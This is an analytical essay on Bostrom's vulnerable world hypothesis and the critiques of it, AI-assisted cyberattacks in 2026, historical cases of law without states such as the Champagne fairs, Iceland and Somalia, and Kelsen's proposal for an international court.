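| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Each gains, or avoids disaster, by acting first |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Millions of people, each doing slight harm | Each gains a little |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people | They misjudge a hidden risk |

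Type 1 depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm it does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions in that year, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

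In a Type 2a world, by contrast, destruction can happen without anyone wanting it. Each superpower in the Cold War could rely on some of its missiles surviving a surprise attack, particularly those on submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have been destroyed. Each would therefore have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. This is a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because a destroyed side cannot retaliate. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent machines could put a leading developer in a similar position, if it had to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

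In Type 2b, far more people share the responsibility. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, the world might be heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, though no single driver or factory could cause it. Bostrom asks how much people would need to gain from a harmful act before half the world did it, and suspects it is less than 1 percent of their annual income. If people became twice as altruistic and the figure rose from 1 to 2 percent, that would avert disaster only where the gain was between 1 and 2 percent.

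Type 0 vulnerabilities are cases of bad luck. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they got this calculation wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere. His example of a pure Type 0 vulnerability is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could also contain a mistake. A world government would offer little protection against Type 0 vulnerabilities, because by definition even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead.

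### Why Type 1 calls for preventive policing

Threats of punishment do not work on people who are willing to die. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. One in a million among 8 billion people is 8,000 people. If the police caught 99 percent of them in time, 80 would get through, and if they caught 99.9 percent, 8 would. Civilisation could survive eight attackers with a bomb each, but not eight who could each kill billions.

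A court that tries people after the event is therefore almost useless against a Type 1 threat. Bostrom instead describes policing that stops people while they are still preparing. His example, the "High-tech Panopticon", uses deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police.

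He says that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would come to less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people the total is $1.12 trillion, or about 0.9 percent of today's world GDP of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the same money buying more in poor countries, world GDP is over $200 trillion and the share is close to 0.5 percent. When the paper came out in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people and a GDP of about $88 trillion at market rates, so the share was 1.2 percent. His claim was then true only at purchasing power parity, where the share was about 0.8 percent.

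The figure of $140 per person per year is an assumption about how far costs might fall, and it looks low. For a thousand people, $140,000 a year would have to cover a thousand devices, the storage and analysis of everything they record, and a share of the cost of officers who watch around the clock. Bostrom suggests the system might save money on ordinary crime, but it could do so only if it worked.

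He also mentions a cheaper and cruder option: locking up anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even this would require remarkably good indicators that wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. If they wrongly flagged one in 1,000, 8 million innocent people would go to prison.

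Watching a smaller group is much easier. Suppose only 100,000 people work in laboratories where they could misuse some discovery, and one person in a million would do so. Before any screening, the chance that the group includes even one such person is about 10 percent. Bostrom favours such measures as a start, including background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies. These measures stop helping once a technology becomes so simple that anyone can use it.

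He also argues that governments should not wait until a danger appears, because a discovery published one week could be in use as a weapon the next, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people inherited it. Safeguards might reduce this danger, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could see the recordings.

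### Why Type 2a calls for global governance

Better policing inside each country does not stop governments from attacking one another. It may make such attacks worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were very good at collecting taxes and drafting soldiers. Bostrom thinks the problem of a safe first strike would be simple to solve if an effective global authority existed. It could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors wherever they needed to go, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. Such an authority could also make every state do its part against a Type 2b problem such as extreme warming.

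Some dangers would require both remedies. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that did not watch its citizens would endanger everyone else. Even if that country were well governed and refused to watch them only because its constitution protects privacy, Bostrom would still compare it to a failed state that shelters pirates, and he says other states "certainly would have ground for complaint". His position amounts to abandoning the rule that states may not interfere in how others govern themselves.

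He asks for less than a full world government, because the authority would need to act only where failure would be devastating. He does not mind where its power comes from. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient.

Courts have only a small role in this scheme. Judges could decide when the police may look at someone's recordings, and Bostrom recommends using times of relative peace to build stronger ways of settling international disputes. But most of what he asks for is enforcement, and the remedy for Type 1 vulnerabilities requires states with far more control over their people than any has today. His argument therefore supports putting something above states, but not doing without them. If states collapsed, somebody would have to build the same policing capacity from nothing.

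Bostrom lists several drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance, such as that they could protect despots against rebellion and remove useful competition between states, but he does not weigh these against the benefits. He concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason for both remedies, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

### Wittes and Blum on threats from far away

In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, who write on law and security, argued that computer networks, drones and biotechnology let individuals and small groups do harm that once took an army, and do it from far away. People are now exposed to attack from strangers in countries where their own government has no authority.

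New technology weakens the bargain central to Hobbes's theory, in which people obey a sovereign in return for protection. Deudney worried about missiles from other states, and Wittes and Blum added the threat from private attackers abroad. They also noted that private companies own most of the networks and laboratories involved, so governments have to rely on these companies for much of the protection.

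Wittes and Blum thought the state still had a role. They wanted governments to cooperate more across borders and to enlist companies to help with protection. A court can establish who carried out an attack, but if the attacker lives abroad, someone in that country has to make the arrest.

### Robin Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), responded to an early version of the paper. He doubted the common belief that small groups are growing more dangerous, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers, because he had never seen a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history. It rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but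 the biggest weapons need large teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

The history of terrorism fits this fairly well. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and money, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty people.

However, a missing trend is weaker evidence against a black ball than it looks, because the danger is a sudden jump. Nobody could have predicted the bomb dropped on Hiroshima from a graph of explosives in the 1930s. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

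Hanson also cited the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" to argue that policy built around extreme and unlikely scenarios may turn out badly. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less. He complained that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of strong governance but not for new dangers. This is the better of his two objections, because Bostrom sets out the argument for surveillance in detail and leaves the argument against it to others, so readers can easily come away with a stronger conclusion than he drew.

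### Nielsen on whether anyone could test the hypothesis

Nielsen takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously and calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". This is the view that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make their own destruction nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks most people in science and technology believe this without having argued for it. In his view, the disagreement is about whether there are cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe, which he calls "recipes for ruin".

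One argument that such technologies do not exist is that nature would have produced them by now. Nielsen replies that nature produces combinations at random and has produced only a tiny fraction of them, while scientists use their understanding to direct their search. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody there would ever have seen a fire. But once chemists learned to produce some oxygen and a hot spark, they could start one that burned across the planet. He has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it.

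He concedes that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since both are about every technology people might ever invent. The danger of an invention also depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

Nielsen considers the High-tech Panopticon an extreme solution and suspects there are better ones. Still, he asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious safeguards. But he offers no design, and a guarantee would have to hold despite changes of government as well as software bugs.

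### Is invention a random draw?

Inventors usually have some idea of what they are working on, unlike people drawing from an urn, who cannot see what colour comes next. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the urn image leads Bostrom to neglect the obvious remedy, which is to investigate what might be invented next. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which others, identify the dangerous branches and avoid pursuing them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can find the part likely to fail without knowing every part.

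Bostrom accepts part of this. He admits that the urn metaphor has limits and suggests that the balls might have different textures, which would give some clue to their colour. He also recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development.

A map of dangerous inventions would show the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing hazardous information. Somebody would also have to stop every country from developing the dangerous technologies, which would again require global governance. The map would still be useful because it could give governments years of warning, whereas they have no warning in Bostrom's urn model, where inventions are drawn blindly.

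Ćirković also thinks the apocalyptic residual can change in size, because totalitarian rule creates many of its members. He names this effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch.

The size of this effect may matter less than it seems. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with some new weapon is unknown, but is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one and a million. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance that there are enough is log₁₀(8,000) / 6, or about 65 percent. With 4,000 it is about 60 percent. This is why Bostrom expects that halving the number of willing attackers would remove only 5 or 10 percent of the Type 1 risk. By the same reasoning, a surveillance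 state that doubled the number of attackers would add only about 5 percentage points, as long as it still caught nearly all of them.

### Can defence keep pace?

Optimists about technology reply that new inventions also protect people. Better vaccines and air filters could limit an engineered epidemic, and a richer world can afford more of both. On this view, slowing research might delay these defenses as well as new weapons.

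Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closing when protection becomes affordable. But protection may arrive too late or not at all, and there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons. Markets may not supply enough protection either. Nielsen points out that safety is largely a public good, so companies provide too little of it because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. He suggests that a tax on dangerous technologies might help.

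### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Computer attacks are a current test of whether destructive power is spreading and whether defenders can keep up. In September 2026, Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reported a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors, according to Derek Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

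The details give some support to Wittes and Blum. AI tools have made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects attacks to become far more autonomous as attackers build more software around the models, and this would let a small group do more.

They give much less support to the idea of a black ball. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had found attackers exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. The rise is in the number of attacks, whereas Hanson asked for evidence that each small attacker can do more harm.

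States also remain heavily involved in cyberattacks. Earlier in the year the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026), and it traced most of them to hostile governments rather than criminals. The agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want. This matters for the hypothesis because extortionists need victims who can still pay, and cheaper tools do not make them want to end civilisation.

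Good practice would stop nearly all of these attacks, but many organisations do not follow it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Some security companies have had to turn clients away for lack of staff and capacity, according to Nicole Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026), though others in the industry dispute how widespread the problem is.

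Even complete success in computer security would not settle whether biological threats can be controlled. A company that loses its files can restore them from a backup and fix the flaw before the next attack, but a vaccine that arrives a year late cannot help the people an epidemic has already killed.

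## Can law keep order where there is no state?

Without states, a court has no government to carry out its rulings, so they matter only if the people who hear them have their own reasons to act on them. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model in which traders have such reasons. The judge in the model has no police and cannot seize goods, but traders who lose a case still pay what he orders.

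### A judge without bailiffs

The trade fairs of Champagne, now in north-eastern France, inspired the model. They were the centre of European long-distance trade around 1200. A merchant there could show a sample, agree to deliver the rest later, then send inferior goods and never come back.

Each deal in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders gain 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner gains more than 1, and the victim loses. To make things as hard as possible, Milgrom and his co-authors assumed that no two traders ever meet twice and that nobody can see how a stranger has behaved before. Under those conditions everybody cheats every time. But they also showed that honesty can survive among people who never meet again, provided that everyone knows everyone else's record, because the next partner can punish what the last one suffered. What strangers lack is information,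 and the judge supplies it:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who was cheated can sue, at some cost, but only if he made the inquiry beforehand.
4. The judge establishes the facts and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheater pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
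6. The judge records any unpaid award and reports it to whoever asks.

A trader with an unpaid award on his record finds no honest partners, so refusing to pay costs him all his future profits. In simplified form, he will pay if

δ / (1 − δ) × (g − Q) ≥ J

where g is the gain from an honest deal, Q is the cost of the inquiry, J is the award and δ, as before, is the weight he gives to the next round. With g = 1, Q = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 9 × 0.9, so he will pay any award up to 8.1.

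This simplified formula covers only the cheater's decision to pay, and it assumes that paying costs him exactly the amount of the award. The full condition in Milgrom and colleagues also sets a minimum, because an award must take away the extra profit from cheating and make it worthwhile for the victim to sue. If cheating brings in 3 instead of 1 and suing is cheap, any award between 2 and 8.1 will deter cheating and still be paid. If δ falls to 0.6, the cheater will pay at most 1.35, which is too little to deter him. Illiquid wealth also lowers the maximum. A merchant who loses half the value of his land when he turns it into silver will pay at most 4.05 instead of 8.1.

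Under this system, each person helps the community by acting in his own interest. Traders make inquiries because they cannot sue otherwise, and a partner who knows they cannot sue will cheat them. Victims sue because they expect to collect. The judge earns fees even when there are no disputes, and he could lose them if he became known for extortion.

Milgrom and his co-authors were less sure about bribery. They found conditions under which honest traders would refuse to pay a judge who threatened to damage their reputations, but they thought it harder to stop a convicted cheat from paying the judge to hide his record. They also admitted that their model has only one trading centre and does not explain how news of a fraud reaches the next town, a problem that a global court would face everywhere.

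### The counts behind the fairs

The model is mathematically sound but describes the Champagne fairs badly. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reviewed the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and concluded that "there were no private judges". The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of public courts. By the 1170s they were also appointing fair-wardens, officials who policed the fairs and later held court at them. By the 1260s these wardens could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and imprison them. Towns and religious houses also ran courts, under powers the counts had granted.

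The counts also protected the roads. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault II wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation, because such attacks would ruin his fairs. A year later, after a similar robbery, the count offered to join a military expedition against the culprit.

Even Milgrom and colleagues' account includes some force. They mention that the fairs controlled who came in and imprisoned merchants caught cheating while still there. Their mechanism was meant to explain what happened to a cheat who had already gone home.

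The evidence for order without a state is stronger when the debtor had left Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that such a debtor could escape its courts by never returning, and that most merchants probably paid because they did not want to lose the fairs. After about 1260 the fair wardens could also formally pursue debtors who had fled. They wrote to the authorities where the debtor was staying, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban everyone under that jurisdiction from the fairs. The authorities in London put the wardens off for seven years, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy.

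Exclusion from trade was an effective penalty in Champagne because the fairs were worth attending, and the counts' soldiers, courts and treaties did much to make them so. The fairs' decline supports this reading. The French crown took over in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 two years later. The formula takes the value of future trade as given, but in Champagne that value depended on a ruler who had the power to protect or destroy it.

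### Why would bystanders punish anyone?

A boycott requires people to give up profitable deals over a wrong done to somebody else. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) ask what would make them do it. They imagine one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. The seller can save the cost of a proper delivery by cheating one of them, and the buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for a round.

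Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer stays away in the next round, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, so cheating is profitable. If the other buyer stays away too, the loss is worth 7.2 today, which is more than the seller saved by cheating.

But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, such as whether a late delivery is a breach or normal. Each judges from private experience that the other cannot see, and a buyer who boycotts alone gives up a good trade for nothing. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that classifies conduct publicly, so that each buyer knows what is wrongful and knows that the other knows it too. The institution could be a court, a guild or village elders.

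Even when the buyers agree, the one who was not cheated needs a reason to help punish the seller. In the model, that buyer joins the boycott to show that the arrangement is still worth supporting. If either buyer lets a wrong pass, the other concludes that joint punishment is over, and the seller can cheat both from then on. The buyers will make the effort only if they expect the rules to protect them when they are cheated themselves, so the rules have to be general, stable, impartial and open to new kinds of complaint. A court that depends on volunteers cannot stay unfair for long, as a court with police can, because it would lose its only means of enforcement.

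This account explains well how such an order holds together, but it is a much weaker guide to starting one. If two buyers each expect the other to do nothing, doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Hadfield and Weingast wrote in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that they did not yet know how to build legal order where none exists, which is the problem people would face after a collapse.

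### Medieval Iceland

Admirers of stateless law like the example of medieval Iceland best. Hadfield and Weingast list it among the places that apparently had law without a central enforcer. Norse settlers arrived from about 870, and until the 1260s Iceland had courts and a law-making assembly but no king, army or police. Its one public official, the Lawspeaker, had no executive power.

A man who won his case had to collect the damages himself or find somebody stronger to help him, and a victim too weak to sue could hand his claim to a more powerful man. Killing usually led to a payment to the dead person's family. A defendant who defied the court risked being outlawed, which meant anyone could lawfully kill him. Farmers attached themselves to a chieftain who supported them in disputes, and could switch to another if he served them badly.

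Gogłoza (2018) argues in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* that libertarians describe this system accurately but leave out most of the population. In the early twelfth century, 4,560 of Iceland's roughly 60,000 people were farmers with full rights, fewer than 8 in 100. Landless adults had to join a farmer's household, could move only during four days each May, and counted as followers of whichever chieftain the farmer had chosen. Competition between chieftains protected heads of households, but everyone else's immediate authority was the farmer they lived with.

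Geloso and Leeson's *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?* compares heights, wages and population growth, and concludes that Icelanders apparently lived as well as people with kings. The data are very crude, a weakness they acknowledge. Icelandic skeletons are about as long as Scandinavian ones and somewhat longer than English ones, but the tallest Icelandic sample contains six people and runs into the sixteenth century, long after Norway had taken over Iceland.

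Their wage comparison is even weaker. They estimate that an Icelandic man earned about 48 grams of silver a year and an Englishman 311. After they adjust for prices, and for the quarter to a half of output that English workers owed their lords, the Englishman can still buy more butter, cheese and tallow, while the Icelander can buy more wool, fish and, they say, beef. For beef, they assume that an Icelandic cow yielded 750 pounds of meat, a weight from nineteenth-century Canada. If medieval cows yielded half that, the Icelander's wage bought about 370 pounds of beef a year and the Englishman's at least 498.

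Iceland compares poorly on population growth in one period. Between 1100 and 1200 its population did not grow, while those of the British Isles, France and Germany each grew by more than a quarter. Geloso and Leeson suggest that Iceland was too remote to share fully in Europe's trade boom, or that people left because others had already taken the best land. Either is possible, but the figures don't rule out that Iceland's institutions were part of the cause.

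None of these measures shows whether people were safe. How the system ended is a better test. Even its admirers, such as a writer in the libertarian newsletter Formulations (1994), accept that it collapsed into violence between 1230 and 1262 and that the king of Norway had to restore order. By then a handful of families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, which people could buy and inherit. A farmer with a grievance against one of these families had few rival chieftains to turn to, and a verdict against the family was hard to enforce when no one could raise a larger following.

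Admirers of Iceland's stateless system often blame its collapse on the tithe, a compulsory church tax introduced in the 1090s. Chieftains who owned churches kept part of the money, which gave them an income that did not depend on pleasing their followers. This explanation may well be right, but it does not make the system a good model for anywhere else. A stateless order has to survive someone gaining a source of income or strength that the others cannot take away, and Iceland's did not.

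The economist David Friedman, who introduced the case to his colleagues in 1979, made a better point in its defence. He estimated that the death rate from violence in those last decades was about the same as the American murder rate of his own time, roughly 10 per 100,000 people a year. The sagas probably missed some deaths among the poor. But if he is roughly right, Iceland's final breakdown was mild compared with many civil wars, though its people had spears and axes rather than artillery.

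### Somalia after 1991

The Somali state collapsed after the dictator Siad Barre fell in January 1991, but its weapons remained. No government controlled the country for many years afterwards.

Leeson, one of the two economists who compared Iceland with its neighbours, argued in *Better Off Stateless* (2007) that Somalis gained from statelessness. He compared 18 indicators between 1985–1990 and 2000–2005, and 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 years to about 48, and infant deaths fell from 152 to about 115 per 1,000 births. Adult literacy, school enrolment and income per person fell. He claimed only that statelessness was better than the government Somalia had had, not that it was better than good government.

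His findings depend heavily on the years he chose. The comparison skips 1991 and 1992, when war and famine killed a few hundred thousand people, and it starts from a low point, because Barre's forces were already fighting a civil war in which they bombed one of the country's largest cities. Some of the gains also had little to do with how Somalia was governed. Aid agencies vaccinated children, emigrants sent money home, and telephones became cheaper everywhere. Geloso and Leeson cite research in which Somali welfare improved more than welfare in some neighbouring countries with governments. This helps answer the objection about worldwide progress, but the underlying numbers are still unreliable because they come from a country without a census or a statistics office. The national averages also include Somaliland in the north, which declared independence in 1991 and built a working government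 with its own police.

Somali clan elders went on settling disputes under customary law, known as *xeer*, which requires a killer's kin to pay compensation together, traditionally a hundred camels for a man. This solves two of the problems in the merchants' model, because everybody knows which group an offender belongs to, and the group will still be there even if he is not. Relatives who may have to pay also have a reason to restrain him. But the system works badly between a strong clan and a weak one, because the strong clan can refuse to pay. Ken Menkhaus, a political scientist who studied Somalia for many years, regarded such local arrangements as a real but fragile source of security.

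From the mid-1990s, businessmen in Mogadishu helped to fund Islamic courts because they were tired of paying gunmen at roadblocks. Most of these courts were based on a single clan, and they had militias to make arrests. In 2006 an alliance of the courts drove the warlords out of the capital, cleared the roadblocks and reopened the port. Residents had a few months of unusual calm before Ethiopian troops invaded in December. One of the alliance's militias became al-Shabaab, the armed group that has fought Somali governments ever since.

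The Islamic courts in Mogadishu are the closest modern example of courts restoring order after a state has collapsed. They did it by raising an army, since a judge's record of an unpaid award did not make anyone give up a roadblock.

### Are people safer without a state?

Estimating how dangerous life without a state usually is requires evidence from many societies. Steven Pinker collected such figures in the book in which he argued that war has declined. In 27 societies without a state, mostly hunters, herders and small farmers, warfare killed an average of 524 per 100,000 people a year. He put the rate for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 60, counting deaths from genocides and man-made famines as well as wars. At 21 archaeological sites, an average of 15 percent of the dead showed signs of violent death.

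The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list contains the most violent cases researchers have found. Archaeologists write more about massacres than about cemeteries without violent deaths, and several of the sites contain only one or two violent deaths, which is weak evidence of war. Many of the living societies also had contact with traders and colonists before anyone counted their dead, so imported weapons, disease and competition for land may have raised the figures.

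Killing rates measured in small groups are unreliable even when the sample is unbiased. If an anthropologist spends ten years with a band of 100 people and sees one killing, the rate comes out at 100 per 100,000 a year. If the true rate is 50, about six in ten such studies will record no killings, and the rest will record at least twice the true rate. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and found in 2013 that most arose from personal quarrels rather than war, and that nearly half came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

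Only an enormous bias could account for the gap between 524 and 60, so most people are probably safer under a functioning state. The figures are much weaker evidence about courts, because they combine societies that had respected mediators with societies that had none. The range is huge, and some stateless peoples were more peaceful than the average state. The figures also describe communities that had lived without a state for generations and had customs for ending feuds, which people whose government has recently fallen would have to invent.

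### Would it work for dangerous technology?

A court that cannot use force depends on four conditions. The offender must need the community again, the community must know who committed the offence, the offender must lose more from exclusion than they gained from the offence, and the victims must still be there to exclude them. All four hold when a merchant sells bad cloth, but some cases involving dangerous technology fail at least one.

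| Case | Needs the community again | Identity known | Exclusion outweighs the gain | Victims survive to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant delivers bad cloth | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Laboratory skips safety measures | Yes | Yes | Only if someone inspects | Until an accident kills too many |
| Hidden group attacks computers for money | Perhaps, under another name | Often not | Rarely | Usually |
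| Armed group can win permanently by surprise | No | Yes | No | Not as a free community |
| Attacker is willing to die | No | Perhaps afterwards | No | Depends on the weapon |

Anonymity weakens the threat of an award in proportion to how often it hides the cheater. Suppose a trader gains 2 by cheating and would pay up to 8.1 to keep his place in the market. If his victims can identify him only one time in five, his expected loss from an award of 8.1 is 1.62. He cheats because that is less than the 2 he gains.

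If an attacker expects to die, δ is zero, and so is the largest award he would pay. The same is true of an attacker whose success would destroy the market or put him in charge of it. The judge can set a higher award, but an offender will pay no more than the value of the future he expects to share with everyone else, and these offenders expect no such future.

The failure to deter carelessness is less obvious, because careless people are often reputable and want to stay in business. Suppose a laboratory saves 2 by skipping a precaution, and this creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a deadly germ. If the judge hears about it only after a release, the expected penalty is 8.1 divided by 1,000, or less than 0.01. An offender who has killed a million people will pay no more than one who has spoiled a shipment of wool, because the condition for paying in the merchants' model does not include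 the victim's loss.

The court could improve on this by treating a skipped precaution as an offence in itself. Inspectors would visit laboratories, the judge would publish the results, and suppliers, insurers and customers would refuse to deal with laboratories that failed or kept the inspectors out. This resembles the Champagne model, with safety records in place of unpaid judgments. It could discipline a large part of an industry without police, as long as laboratories needed outside suppliers and those suppliers cared about their standing.

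But a boycott is much harder to make work when it is meant to stop someone from getting a dangerous ingredient than when it is meant to punish. A merchant loses nearly all his trade if 95 of his 100 partners refuse to deal with him, but a group that wants the DNA of a lethal virus needs only one seller. If the group asks 100 suppliers, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one sells is about 63 percent.

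Given time, customary law has sometimes contained the violence caused by a new weapon. The Enga live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, where the national government has little presence. Around 1990, their fighters began to replace bows with shotguns and military rifles. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu found that deaths rose steeply and that hired gunmen took over much of the fighting. Over the next two decades, people grew tired of the fighting, and elders and village courts settled more disputes through compensation before they spread. The Enga could learn from experience because each battle killed dozens at most and most people survived, but a society might not get a second chance after an engineered epidemic.

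The remaining case is a laboratory that has armed guards, already has what it needs, and ignores the court. Shutting it out of trade would come too late, and waiting for it to care about its reputation could be fatal, so somebody has to close it by force. A court might raise its own force, as the courts in Mogadishu did, but if it can reliably enforce its rulings this way throughout a territory, and people accept its right to do so, it has become a state in Weber's sense.

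## Do states obey international courts, and who makes them?

Where states still exist, a court does not need its own army, because governments can enforce its rulings. In *Peace through Law* (1944), the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that the world should therefore build the court first, with power over every dispute between states, and leave a world parliament and police force for later.

### Kelsen's plan

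Kelsen thought a federal world state would be the best guarantee of peace, but he did not expect governments to accept one. Bandeira Galindo (2014), in *A paz (ainda) pela jurisdição compulsória?*, describes him as looking for something stronger than the League of Nations but short of a world state.

Kelsen called international law "primitive" because it resembled the law of what he took to be the oldest societies. In those societies, law came from custom, and the victim's relatives punished a killing themselves and could take revenge on any member of the killer's group. Similarly, the basic rules of international law came from custom, an injured state enforced its own rights through reprisals or war, and a whole population suffered for what its government had done.

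Kelsen still regarded this as law. As Krešić (2019) explains in *The Role of Peace in Kelsen and Lauterpacht's Theories of International Law*, he thought that a legal order forbids force in general and permits it only as a punishment for a wrong. On this view, a family that avenges a murder acts on the community's behalf, even though nobody appointed it. In Weber's account, the state claims the monopoly of force for itself, but Kelsen thought a community could have such a monopoly even if its members did all the enforcing.

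Under this arrangement, nobody impartial decides who is in the wrong. In *Compulsory Adjudication of International Disputes* (1943), Kelsen pointed out that each state judges for itself whether another has violated its rights, and may then go to war. The accused state also judges its own case, so both can claim to be enforcing the law. A world parliament would not solve this problem by passing better laws, because states would still disagree about who had broken them.

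He proposed a treaty whose members would give up war and reprisals, bring all their disputes to a court, and carry out its decisions in good faith. He allowed no exception for "political" disputes, because an exception would let a government escape any case by calling it political. He also thought states would accept a court more easily than other world institutions. They already let international judges decide by majority, though almost everything else between states required unanimity. They had also rarely refused to carry out an arbitrator's award after agreeing to arbitration.

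Kelsen would have liked an international police force, independent of national armies, to enforce the court's judgments, but he admitted that this would amount to a world state. So he left enforcement to the states, under the supervision of a central body. According to von Bernstorff's *The international judiciary as the functional center of universal law* (2010), Kelsen's draft constitution for a new world organisation gave this task to a council of the great powers. If a country seized a neighbour's province and ignored a judgment to give it back, the council would organise action against it.

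This plan could work against a small country, but enforcing a judgment against a great power would require the others to risk a world war. The plan therefore has the same difficulty as Saint-Pierre's in the cases that matter most.

A more basic objection is that courts inside a country work because a government has already disarmed the parties. On this view, Kelsen had the sequence backwards, and a court without a settled power behind it can only give advice. The British jurist J. L. Brierly could not see how even an effective court would have prevented a conflict like the First World War.

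Kelsen argued that courts existed long before parliaments, and that a central executive came last. Early judges decided who was right and left the winner to enforce the decision. Kelsen expected international law to develop in the same order.

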